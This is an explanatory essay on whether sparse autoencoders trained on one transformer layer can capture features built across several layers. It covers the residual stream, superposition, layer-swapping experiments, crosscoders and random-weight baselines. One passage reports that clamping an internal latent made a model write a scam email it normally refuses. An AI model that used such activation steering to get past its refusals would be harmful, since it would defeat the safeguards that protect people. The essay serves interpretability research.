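# Whether features learned from a single layer's activations can capture computation that spans layers

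## What a sparse autoencoder learns from one layer

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. Most language models are transformers, which pass their input through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Researchers normally train an SAE on the vectors of numbers (the "activations") that appear at one place in that stack. The SAE learns a long list of directions, many of which match recognisable things such as a landmark, a language or a type of bug in code.

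Researchers often treat the directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns as the units the model computes with. Critics object that much of a transformer's computation involves several layers, or depends on what later layers do with an activation, so the values at one layer cannot reveal it. The strength of this objection depends on where in the layer the SAE's training activations come from, and on what "involves several layers" means.

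### The residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

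$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part reads it. Unrolled, this gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \text{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \text{MLP}_k(h'_k) \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector the model starts from for that token. After layer 20 the stream is therefore the embedding plus forty additions.

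An attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention module) takes in the stream at its own position and every earlier one, so it can carry information from one position to another. An MLP takes in the stream only at its own position. It maps that vector into a higher-dimensional space, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and projects the result back to the original dimension. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token.

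All layers share one vector space, so people can speak of a direction in the residual stream without naming a layer. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) uses this to study "global" directions, although the activations of one particular layer determine each of them. Each layer adds its output to the stream. As *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out, the output of layer 3 is still in the total at layer 30, but layer 30 cannot separate it from what other layers have added since. An SAE at layer 30 receives the same total.

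### Superposition

The residual stream of a mid-sized model has a few thousand dimensions, but the model presumably represents far more than a few thousand properties of text. The superposition hypothesis is that it does this with overlapping directions. A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents or computes with. A space of $m$ dimensions holds at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so if there are more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap, and a readout along one picks up a bit of the others. This interference does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

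Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share a single dimension. One feature can be thought of as pushing that dimension's value up and the other as pushing it down. A decoder with a ReLU (a function that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero) recovers both features almost perfectly as they become rarer, but the best purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

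Superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. Its main support is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but Barez and colleagues note that this can also happen when features do not outnumber neurons. A further reason to look beyond single coordinates in the residual stream is that no operation there singles out the coordinate axes, so we would not particularly expect a feature to line up with one.

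### The autoencoder

*Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained SAEs on an open model from Meta, lists the method's assumptions about activations: they are sums of independent, interpretable features; each feature has its own direction, and the length along that direction gives the feature's strength; only a few features are active at a time; and there are more features than dimensions. If these assumptions hold, one can try to recover the directions from example activations alone.

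An SAE has one wide hidden layer. Given an activation vector $x$, it computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is a *latent*, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. (Many papers call latents "features", which assumes the very thing in dispute.) Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise a loss. In the form that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, it is

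$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[ \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\| \right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes each active latent in proportion to its strength, which pushes most of them to zero. The column length $\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$ keeps the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking $z_i$ and lengthening the column to match, which would not make the latents any sparser.

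In a toy example, activations have two coordinates and the dictionary has three latents, with unit directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same directions, the biases are zero, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, then $x$ = (2, 0) and the encoder's raw scores are 2, −1 and −1. The two negative scores are interference, and the ReLU removes them, leaving $z$ = (2, 0, 0). The reconstruction is exact, so the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

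If the first two features are both present with strength 1, then $x$ = (0.5, 0.87) and the scores are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Both correct latents activate, but at half the strength they should have, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the length of the original. The squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 0.35. The average number of active latents over these two inputs, known as L0, is 1.5.

The penalty also biases latents slightly toward zero. In the case with one feature, $z_1$ = 1.95 would give a loss of 0.1975, slightly lower than the loss at the correct value of 2. This "shrinkage" led researchers to other ways of enforcing sparsity. Top-k SAEs, which keep the $k$ largest latents and zero the rest, and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, are still trained to reconstruct the same vector.

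The loss contains the activation vector, the SAE's own weights and $\lambda$, but no weights from later layers of the model. If two models shared their first 20 layers and differed in every layer above, training an SAE on layer 20 with the same text and random seed would give the same dictionary for both. Later layers do have an indirect influence, since the model's original training shaped the lower layers to be useful to the upper ones. The activations may well carry traces of that, but the SAE isn't trained to find them.

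### Which vectors the SAE rebuilds

In early work, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, 2023) sampled activations from the residual stream, the MLP sublayer or the attention sublayer. The objection that features from a single layer miss computation spanning several layers is stronger at some of these sites than at others.

An SAE on the residual stream works with the sum of everything the layers so far have written. If several layers wrote pieces of one feature, those pieces have merged before the SAE receives the vector. Templeton and colleagues chose the stream at the middle of their model partly for this reason. They also chose it because the stream is smaller than the MLP layer, so the SAE needs less compute, and because they guessed that abstract features would be most common halfway through the model. The drawback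 is that a latent found in the stream at layer 20 does not show where it was written, so it could have come from layer 2 or layer 20.

An SAE on an MLP's output, by contrast, finds only what that MLP wrote, so the location is certain. But if three MLPs jointly write a feature, each output contains only a fragment, which may be too faint or too mixed with other things for the SAE to learn a latent for it. The output also omits the MLP's input. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input, for MLPs, and reserve single-layer SAEs for the residual stream. Attention outputs are the least studied of the three sites.

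### What single-layer SAEs have found

Cunningham and colleagues reported in 2023 that, in small models, their latents were on average easier to interpret than neurons, as measured by automated scores of how well a verbal description predicts when a unit is active. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the middle-layer residual stream. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

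"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active on mentions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images. Another latent was active both on code with security holes and on general discussion of security holes. The paper also tests whether latents can change the model's behaviour by clamping them, which means forcing them to a chosen value while the model runs. With a scam-email latent clamped to ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. In another test, the model had claimed to "forget" a word on request, which a transformer cannot do. With a latent for inner conflict clamped to twice its maximum, the model gave the word and said that it could not forget it.

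These experiments show that later layers respond to the directions. They are weaker evidence about what those layers do on ordinary text, because ordinary text does not produce values ten times the maximum. The authors also chose the examples themselves and said they were not a representative sample. As a rough comparison, they built steering directions by hand, subtracting the activations on a few negative examples from those on positive ones. In most cases these directions failed to change behaviour as intended, even where the SAE latent had worked.

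The SAEs left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which leaves roughly 12 million live ones. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them all in every layer would take much more computing power than training the model had. They also said they had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents captured the model's computation.

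Single-layer SAEs remain in use. In 2025, McDougall and colleagues released Gemma Scope 2, a set of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. A survey by Barez and colleagues describes it as one of the main open resources for models above 10 billion parameters. The survey also describes a 2026 method by Miller and colleagues that fine-tunes a language model together with an SAE and pushes the SAE's directions towards right angles, so that each activation has only one sparse decomposition. Changing the model to suit the dictionary is one way to avoid the difficulty of finding the right dictionary for an unmodified model.

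### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes *features of the activations*, which help explain the statistical structure of the activations, from *features of the model*, which the model's own computations use. The post raises the concern that studying each layer's activations in isolation is likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model.

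An SAE can learn latents that describe a layer's activations well but not how later layers use them. Suppose two features have directions at right angles and nearly always occur together, each with strength 1. With two separate latents, the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with strength 1.41, for a penalty of $1.41\lambda$, so the SAE's loss is lower with the merged latent. If a later MLP uses only one of the features, the merged latent still describes the data well but doesn't show which feature the MLP uses.

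Readable latents are not enough to tell which of the two one has found. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who constrained SAEs so that their directions barely moved from random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, which is a reason to be cautious about high scores. Interventions provide better evidence. Barez and colleagues suggest testing whether removing a latent removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the matching behaviour, and whether its effects stay within that concept. All three tests require running the later layers, which is not part of training the SAE.

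### Three meanings of "spans layers"

"Computation that spans layers" can mean three things, and whether one layer's activations can capture it has a different answer for each.

A *persistent feature* is one that the model computes once and then carries along the residual stream. For example, an MLP in layer 3 might mark a passage as French, and layer 30 can still use that mark. This is the easiest case for a single-layer SAE, because an SAE at any layer in between has a chance of finding the feature. But a single SAE doesn't show that the French latent at layer 10 and the one at layer 25 represent the same feature.

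In a *multi-step circuit*, a later layer reads an intermediate feature and turns it into a different one. The standard example is induction. A head in an early layer marks each token with the token before it, and a head in a later layer uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time and predict it again. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which one head writes to the residual stream and a head in a later layer reads from it. An SAE between the two heads might well find the mark, but the step from mark to prediction is in the later head's weights, which one layer's activations do not contain.

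In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers acting roughly in parallel jointly construct a feature. For example, the MLPs of layers 17 and 18 might each write half of the signal that a string is a web address. The choice of site matters most in this case, because an SAE trained on either MLP's output, or on the residual stream between the two layers, receives only half the signal, while one trained on the stream after layer 18 receives all of it.

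## How several layers can build one feature together

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic listed cross-layer superposition, in which several layers build one feature together, among the limitations of their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. They believed that many features in large models are spread over layers, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) often doesn't favor one layer over another, or favor keeping a feature inside a single layer. They doubted, for instance, that it makes a difference in GPT-2 whether the 17th or the 18th MLP implements a feature. They suspected that the problem begins in fairly small, shallow models and gets worse with scale.

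Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream as a partial remedy for cross-layer superposition, but this does not help with a feature that later layers have yet to finish building. They thought such features would remain impossible to interpret properly, and called the issue very fundamental. Cross-layer superposition also makes it harder to use transcoders on MLPs, as they wanted to do, because a transcoder for one MLP learns to predict only that MLP's share of the feature.

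In July, Chris Olah, a co-author of that paper, returned to the problem in "The Next Five Hurdles", a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier, he would have called superposition the most important open problem in mechanistic interpretability, but researchers had since made enough progress on it that he turned to five other obstacles, including cross-layer superposition. He considers a 100-layer model whose circuits have fewer steps than the model has layers. A ten-step circuit, for example, has an average of ten layers per step, and the model can divide a step among them. Olah was fairly hopeful about the hurdles overall because researchers can work on one without waiting for another. Both texts state what their authors expected of large models, but neither includes a measurement of how common cross-layer superposition is.

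### Why neighbouring layers can act in parallel

The residual stream makes this kind of sharing easy, because each layer adds to a running sum. Leave attention and normalisation aside, and let $x$ be the stream just before the MLP of layer 5. After the MLPs of layers 5 and 6, the stream holds

$$x + \text{MLP}_5(x) + \text{MLP}_6\big(x + \text{MLP}_5(x)\big)$$

Layer 6 comes after layer 5 only in the sense that $\text{MLP}_5(x)$ is part of its input. If that extra input hardly changes the output of layer 6, the sum is close to

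$$x + \text{MLP}_5(x) + \text{MLP}_6(x)$$

and a single MLP containing the neurons of both layers would produce exactly this. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, therefore describe two layers as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection through which the earlier layer can influence the later one.

The approximation is good when layer 5's output is small compared with the rest of the stream, or lies along directions that layer 6's neurons barely respond to. It is bad when layer 6 depends on something layer 5 wrote, as in a multi-step circuit. The same two layers can act in parallel for one feature while acting in sequence for another.

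In ordinary superposition, a feature corresponds to a combination of many neurons in one MLP. If two MLPs together behave like one wide MLP, a feature can use neurons from both. Lindsey and colleagues think this might be quite natural when the model has more layers than the circuit has steps. Layer 7 receives only the total of the earlier layers' contributions, so a contribution from layer 5 has the same effect as an equal one from layer 6.

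### An illustration with two features

In an invented example, suppose that $f$ is 1 when a string is a web address and $g$ is 1 when it is a file path, and that both are usually 0. The MLPs of layers 5 and 6 write along the same direction of the stream, where the value starts at zero. Layer 5 writes $f + g$ and layer 6 writes $f - g$. Both layers compute these values from other directions that were in place before layer 5. The arithmetic shows what an SAE would receive at each site.

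| The string is | $f$ | $g$ | Layer 5 writes $f + g$ | Layer 6 writes $f - g$ | Stream after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a web address | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a file path | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

An SAE on layer 5's MLP output gets the same value, 1, for a web address and a file path, so it would probably learn one latent that responds to both, and more training data would not help it split them.

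Layer 6's output is less ambiguous, since a web address gives 1 and a file path gives −1. For a file path, the layer is removing the signal that layer 5 added. But an SAE trained on layer 6's output might learn a latent for file paths, which could easily mislead a researcher into concluding that the layer passes on the information that the string is a file path.

Both outputs together remove the ambiguity, because (1, 1) means a web address and (1, −1) means a file path. Half their sum is $f$, and half their difference is $g$. This is the basic argument for training one dictionary on several layers.

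After layer 6, the stream holds $2f$ and no $g$ in this direction, so an SAE there can learn a clean latent for web addresses. An SAE on the stream between the two layers would learn the same ambiguous latent as an SAE on layer 5's output.

That last SAE's latent correctly describes an unfinished sum, because the direction is still ambiguous between web addresses and file paths at that point in the model. The information that layer 6 will use to separate the two cases is already in the stream, but along other directions. A researcher would be wrong only to treat "web address or file path" as a unit the model computes with.

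The objection is therefore strongest at MLP outputs and in the residual stream before a feature is complete, and mostly no longer applies after that point. In a real model, nobody knows in advance which layer completes a given feature, and different features are presumably completed at different depths. Moving the SAE to the last layer doesn't solve this, because features that mattered earlier may be gone by then, as $g$ is here.

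The table would look the same if layer 6 used layer 5's output and corrected it, which would make this a multi-step circuit. Distinguishing the two cases requires an intervention, such as hiding layer 5's output from layer 6 and checking whether layer 6 still writes $f - g$.

### Pairwise ANDs spread over every layer

The example with $f$ and $g$ involves two layers and one direction. Interpretability researchers have also discussed a constructed network in which cross-layer superposition affects everything the network computes.

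The network receives $d$ features, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, and only a few are present at a time. It has to compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only when both features are present. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs, so 1,000 input features give 499,500 ANDs. Theorists have shown that a single MLP layer can approximate all of them with only about $d$ neurons. In one version, each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and activates only if at least two of them are present. Each pair falls within the subsets of many neurons, and the average activation of those neurons estimates the pair's AND well as long as few inputs are present at once. Even this single layer uses superposition, because each neuron contributes to a very large number of ANDs.

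A single layer's computation can be spread over several layers by splitting the residual stream into two orthogonal subspaces, one for inputs and one for outputs, and assigning each of the original layer's neurons to a randomly chosen MLP in the stack. Every MLP takes its input from the first subspace and writes only to the second, so no MLP's output changes another MLP's input. The network therefore works as if all its neurons were in one large layer.

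No single MLP fully computes any of the ANDs, so working one out from neuron activations requires combining neurons from all the layers. With ten layers, the residual stream after layer 5 contains contributions from about half the neurons for each pair, so every AND is at roughly half its final strength and is noisier than it will be at the end. An SAE trained there would probably find a confusing mixture of half-computed values. After the last MLP, an SAE only has to separate many overlapping directions, which is the usual problem for SAEs.

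The order of the layers makes no difference to this network's output, because no layer depends on another. Deleting one of the ten layers would remove about a tenth of the neurons for each AND, so every AND would get slightly worse but none would vanish. In the example with $f$ and $g$, swapping the layers is also harmless, but deleting either one ruins the feature, because the stream is left with $f - g$ or $f + g$.

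### Deleting and swapping layers in trained models

Both examples were designed to exhibit cross-layer superposition, so they are not evidence that training produces it. Such evidence would be a feature in a trained model that several layers contribute to independently, where no single layer's contribution is enough to produce the feature.

The oldest relevant experiments delete a layer and check whether the network still works. In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that ResNets, image-recognition networks with a running sum much like a transformer's residual stream, still work after losing a layer, while convolutional networks without such a sum do not. An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports the same experiment on transformers, apparently for the first time. The first layer was crucial, but deleting any other layer raised perplexity,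 a measure of how badly a model predicts text, almost imperceptibly.

The appendix describes the earlier ResNet results as strong support for the idea that adjacent layers encode fundamentally similar representations. On that reading, deleting a layer does little damage because its neighbours already represent most of the same things. The network of pairwise ANDs would also lose very little if a layer were deleted, though in its case because each layer holds only a small part of everything. The deletion result therefore doesn't favour either explanation.

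In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers from language models and swapped adjacent ones. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust. The greater robustness of deeper models is roughly what we would expect from Olah's argument about depth, since they have more layers to spare for each step of a circuit.

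Swapping is the more informative of the two interventions here. Swapping layers 5 and 6 should break the computation if layer 6 depends on something layer 5 has just written, but do little harm if they act in parallel. Models mostly keep working after such swaps, which is evidence that much of what a layer does doesn't depend on the layer immediately before it, so treating the layers as almost parallel branches is at least a reasonable approximation.

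Even if swapping two adjacent layers does little harm, the layers may not be building features together. They could be working in parallel on separate features, each computed entirely within one layer. Multi-step circuits can also survive a swap if their steps are several layers apart. Prediction accuracy is also a coarse measure, since a model could lose thousands of rare features with hardly any effect on its average accuracy. At the lower end of the range, the models lost more than a quarter of their accuracy, so some of the layers clearly did matter or depend on their order.

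From these and other experiments, Lad and colleagues hypothesise four stages of processing, which they think are common to the eight models they studied. Early layers combine information from nearby tokens. The next layers gradually refine features of the task and the people or things the text mentions. In the second half of the model, the residual stream moves towards predictions of the next token, and the last layer removes unneeded features that would add noise. If this is right, many features in the second stage are still incomplete at whichever of its layers one places an SAE. The hypothesis also gives reason to doubt that an SAE at the last layer would find these features.

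### Features that form gradually

Gradual refinement could mean that several layers each write part of a feature in parallel, or that each layer improves on what the previous one wrote. *Some additional SAE thoughts*, a post by a researcher who worked on an early SAE paper, describes a small experiment on how gradual the process is.

The researcher trained a stack of MLP layers with a residual stream and no attention. The input was a pair of items, each from a list of, for example, 500, and the network had to learn the right output for every pair. Each layer could have handled its own share of the pairs, in which case some pairs would have been correct after the first layer or two, more after the next, and so on. Or every layer could have contributed something to every pair, in which case nearly all of them would have become correct only towards the end.

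The results were closer to the second possibility. The average error fell almost in a straight line over the later layers, and most individual pairs became correct only near the end. The researcher also used gradients to measure how strongly the correct output for a pair depended on each layer's weights, and no layer stood out.

This is good evidence that features formed gradually in a toy network, but not quite evidence of cross-layer superposition, because the experiment did not test whether the layers' contributions were independent. A network in which each layer corrects the one before could produce the same curves. The researcher called the experiment far from decisive, but thought it more likely, given the result, that real models refine features layer by layer. The researcher also suggested, more speculatively, that the intermediate stages have no natural description of their own.

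The stream may contain unfinished features alongside finished ones, which would be a problem for SAEs. Suppose the model has everything it needs to compute a feature by layer 10 but doesn't use the feature until layer 20. An SAE at layer 15 still has to reconstruct whatever is in the stream there, so it may use many latents for intermediate values that mean little to anyone. Half-built features may also be one reason SAEs fail to reconstruct part of the activations. As an example from real models, the researcher cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who used linear probes to find latitude and longitude in the Llama models. An SAE might well learn a direction for latitude once the model has fully built its representation, but it is unclear what an SAE a few layers earlier would learn.

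Lindsey and colleagues also saw features form gradually over layers in the weights of a crosscoder, but they cautioned that one layer may produce a feature and the next may only amplify it. An SAE after the first of those layers would find the feature, so amplification is not a problem for single-layer methods.

Research on factual recall has a similar ambiguity. MEMIT, a method that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits thousands of facts in a language model by changing the weights of several consecutive MLPs. Their tracing experiments suggested that a range of MLP layers helps to recall a fact about a person or thing. MEMIT therefore calculates what the residual stream should contain after the last of these layers and gives each layer a share of the required change. After the edit, each layer writes only part of the new fact. This shows that a transformer can recall a fact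 stored across several layers, but because the researchers chose that division, it doesn't show whether training stores facts this way.

### A direct comparison in attention layers

The most direct test comes from attention layers rather than MLPs. An attention head computes a value vector at every token position, and its output at a later position depends on a weighted average of these vectors. In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained one SAE on the value vectors from layer 4 of an 18-layer model, one on those from layer 10, and one on both together. They chose layers 4 and 10 because those layers contained the clearest induction heads.

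At the same reconstruction error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active latents as the two single-layer SAEs combined. With the same number of active latents, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower. Jermyn and colleagues consider this significant evidence of attention representations that span layers.

Persistent features could produce the same result. Value vectors depend on what is already in the stream, so a feature computed in layer 2 and still present at layer 10 can appear in both sets. Two separate SAEs would each use a latent for it, while the joint SAE needs only one. If every feature appeared at both layers, the joint SAE would need half as many active latents, which is about what the team found. The experiment therefore shows that the two layers have a lot in common, but not that either holds only part of a feature. The parallel picture is also most plausible for neighbouring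 layers, and layers 4 and 10 are six layers apart.

The same team tried dictionaries whose latents write to the attention outputs of several layers. These gave a better trade-off between error and sparsity, and somewhat simpler circuit diagrams, than a separate SAE for each attention output. This result bears more directly on whether layers build a feature together, because attention outputs are what the layers add to the residual stream, and a feature that persists in the stream doesn't automatically reappear in them. However, two heads in different layers could still copy the same feature independently, which would again be redundancy.

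Perhaps the most suggestive result concerns attention heads within one layer. In work they presented as preliminary, Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders that follow information from one token position to another. Each latent could combine all the heads in the layer in one version, but had to use a single head in the other. At equal error, the single-head version needed roughly two to four times as many active latents, and its latents were harder to interpret. Heads in the same layer work exactly in parallel, so training seems not to confine a feature to one parallel unit when several are available. If neighbouring layers are almost parallel, features might spread over them too, though this is an argument by analogy.

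The evidence from trained models is indirect. The layer-swapping experiments suggest that neighbouring layers can act in parallel, and the attention experiments suggest that layers share representations. None of these experiments identifies a specific feature in a language model and shows that two or more layers must each supply part of it.

### Counting features across layers

It is still unclear how much cross-layer superposition could add to a model's capacity. In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues found no published bound on the number of features a model can represent when those features are spread across layers. The existing bounds apply to one activation vector of a given width. For example, for a single linear readout to work for every combination of $k$ active features, the vector's width must grow almost as fast as $k^2$.

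Adding up the widths of all the layers does not extend such a bound, because the layers depend on one another. A bound would also have to specify which activations the features are read from. In the example with $f$ and $g$, a researcher who records both MLP outputs can recover two features from a single direction, but layer 7 receives only the sum along that direction and can recover only $f$. Counting the features the researcher can recover would therefore overstate how many the model can use.

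Shi and colleagues distinguish joint access to several layers from access only to the state that one layer passes to the next. They add that if apparent cross-layer features turn out to be produced by one layer and amplified by later ones, single-site analyses may describe the bottlenecks that matter.

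## What one layer's activations do not show about the model's computation

Even if a single layer built every feature, an SAE trained on that layer's activations might still miss the features the model uses. Apollo Research's post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes this more general form of the objection. It suggests defining features of the activations as whatever gives the shortest description, in bits, of a layer's activations, and features of the model as whatever makes the model's causal graph simplest. In this graph, each feature is a node, with a line to every later feature it helps compute. The graph is simpler when it has few lines and separate groups of nodes for separate jobs. Training an SAE rewards something close to a short description of the activations, not a simple graph.

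### Two models with the same activations

Suppose models A and B have the same first 20 layers, and layer 20 represents the ages of two people in the text, Ann and Bob, along two orthogonal directions. Model A's later layers use each age separately, for instance to fill in a form. Model B's later layers use only the difference between the ages, to work out who is older. If Ann is 40 and Bob is 35, the later layers compute with 40 and 35 in model A, but with 5 in model B.

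An SAE at layer 20 therefore learns the same dictionary for both models. A dictionary with one latent per age describes model A's computation well but model B's badly. A larger dictionary might contain latents for both ages and for the difference between them, but it would not show which of these a given model uses.

Let $p$ be the distribution of activations at a layer and $W$ the weights of all later layers. The SAE's dictionary depends only on $p$ and the random seed, while the model's features depend on both $p$ and $W$. If two choices of $W$ give different features for the same $p$, the dictionary must be wrong for at least one of them. Statisticians would then call the features unidentified, meaning that no amount of data from $p$ can determine them. A better SAE doesn't help, and neither does any other method that uses only $p$.

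This argument concerns only what could happen. A real model's layers are trained together rather than assembled from arbitrary halves, so layer 20 of model B might well have come to represent the age difference directly. If training usually does this, SAEs could be right most of the time, but that isn't guaranteed, and how often they are right is an empirical question.

### What the later layers receive

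One reader of the post replied that a layer's activations are a very good place to look, because they contain all the information the model needs for its prediction. The residual stream does contain this information, because each layer computes its output only from the stream after the previous layer. For example, given the later weights, the vectors after layer 20 at all token positions determine everything the model computes afterwards. One position or one MLP's output would not be enough, since later layers also receive earlier positions and the rest of the stream.

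Layers pass information to later layers only through the residual stream, so if layer 30 uses a feature that several earlier layers built, the information for it must be in the stream after layer 29.

But the prompt is sufficient in the same sense, since it and the weights together determine the output, and no one expects to learn how a model works by reading prompts. In the example of the ages, the difference can be computed from either model's stream by subtracting 35 from 40, but the activations don't show that only model B does this subtraction.

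### Structure that the model ignores

The post works through four cases in which a description of the activations can differ from the model's features. In the first, a small model receives two numbers, $x$ and $y$, which always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but the model treats them as if they were independent. For instance, $y$ might always equal $x^2$ in the data while the model computes $2x + 3y$, a formula it would also apply to points off the parabola. An SAE could use many latents to describe stretches of the parabola, even though the model's computation doesn't use the parabola.

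Text contains far more regularities than any model can learn to use. A model's activations are transformations of the text, so they retain many of these regularities, including some the model doesn't use. One paper concludes that fully explaining the activations can therefore be harder than explaining what the model does.

An experiment with untrained language models gives some idea of how much an SAE can find in this way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on those of versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions had the weights from before training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, with or without the trained embeddings. None of the random-weight versions has learned to process text,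 so what an SAE finds in them must come mostly from the text and the architecture.

In a control experiment, the trained models ran on noise. A new random vector replaced a token's embedding every time the token appeared.

Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE. For each latent, a language model wrote a description based on text examples that activated it. The model then received new examples with some tokens marked, and had to identify those in which the marked tokens activated the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for random models were close to those for trained models, and both were well above the control. Sixteen latents sampled from the largest trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, while sampled latents from the control scored around 0.5. Reconstruction measures for the random models were also mostly closer to those for the trained models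 than to those for the control.

The likely reason is that a random transformer still gives each token its own vector, and the token remains recognisable many layers later. In one random model, a latent at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", in a company's name and in "Tony Stark". Its activations are easy to describe and predict, so such a latent scores well without representing anything about meaning.

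Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models. Some latents in the largest trained model were active on many different tokens and still had descriptions that worked, which was not the pattern in the random versions. The description scores do not capture this difference, and may be lower for abstract latents, since the trained model's scores tended to fall in its later layers.

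There are two proposed explanations for why an SAE can decompose the activations of models with random weights. The first is that text is already a sparse mixture of components and the random layers preserve this. If $x = Dz$, where $z$ has few non-zero entries, then multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a mixture of the same sparse entries along new directions. The second is that random layers make their input sparser. Small experiments gave some support to both explanations but did not settle which matters more in transformers.

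### What the random models say about SAEs

In an early version of their paper, Heap and colleagues concluded that SAEs may give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has a narrower title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In that version, they say they do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models. The narrower reading fits their evidence better, because their measure of spread does distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

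Interpretability researchers made much the same point in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (the salmon refers to a study that cast doubt on brain-scan research). One recalled that in 2023 Anthropic had trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE learned latents for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but Anthropic's researchers could make little sense of the others. They concluded that training the model gives its activations a richer structure than the tokens alone would.

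*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite of tests for SAEs and compares SAEs on layer 10 of the trained Pythia-1B with SAEs on the same layer before training. The trained model's SAEs did clearly better on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise, say, a profession or a programming language. They did only slightly better on description scores. The untrained model's activations still contained information useful for the probing tasks, since a linear classifier on its full residual stream reached 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained model.

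Two further comparisons in SAEBench involve deleting latents. In spurious correlation removal, researchers delete latents for a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier that should recognise professions, and check whether the classifier improves. The trained model scored higher on this test. In targeted probe perturbation, deleting the latents for one class should harm the classifier for that class and no other, and the untrained model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues warned that comparing these scores between models can mislead, since classifiers on the untrained model start from a lower accuracy. Chanin later audited the suite in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using either metric. Sparse probing is therefore the main remaining result in favour of the trained model. It is a fairly good result, but it shows only that the latents match human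 categories and does not establish that later layers use them.

Better metrics are possible. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a similar check on CLIP, a model that links images with captions, using untrained SAEs and random activations as baselines. Scores based on matching latents to human labels dropped sharply for both baselines, but another metric hardly changed. A metric that passes such a check can rule out some meaningless latents, but it can't distinguish the two models in the example of the ages, because both are trained and their activations are identical.

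### Testing whether the model uses a latent

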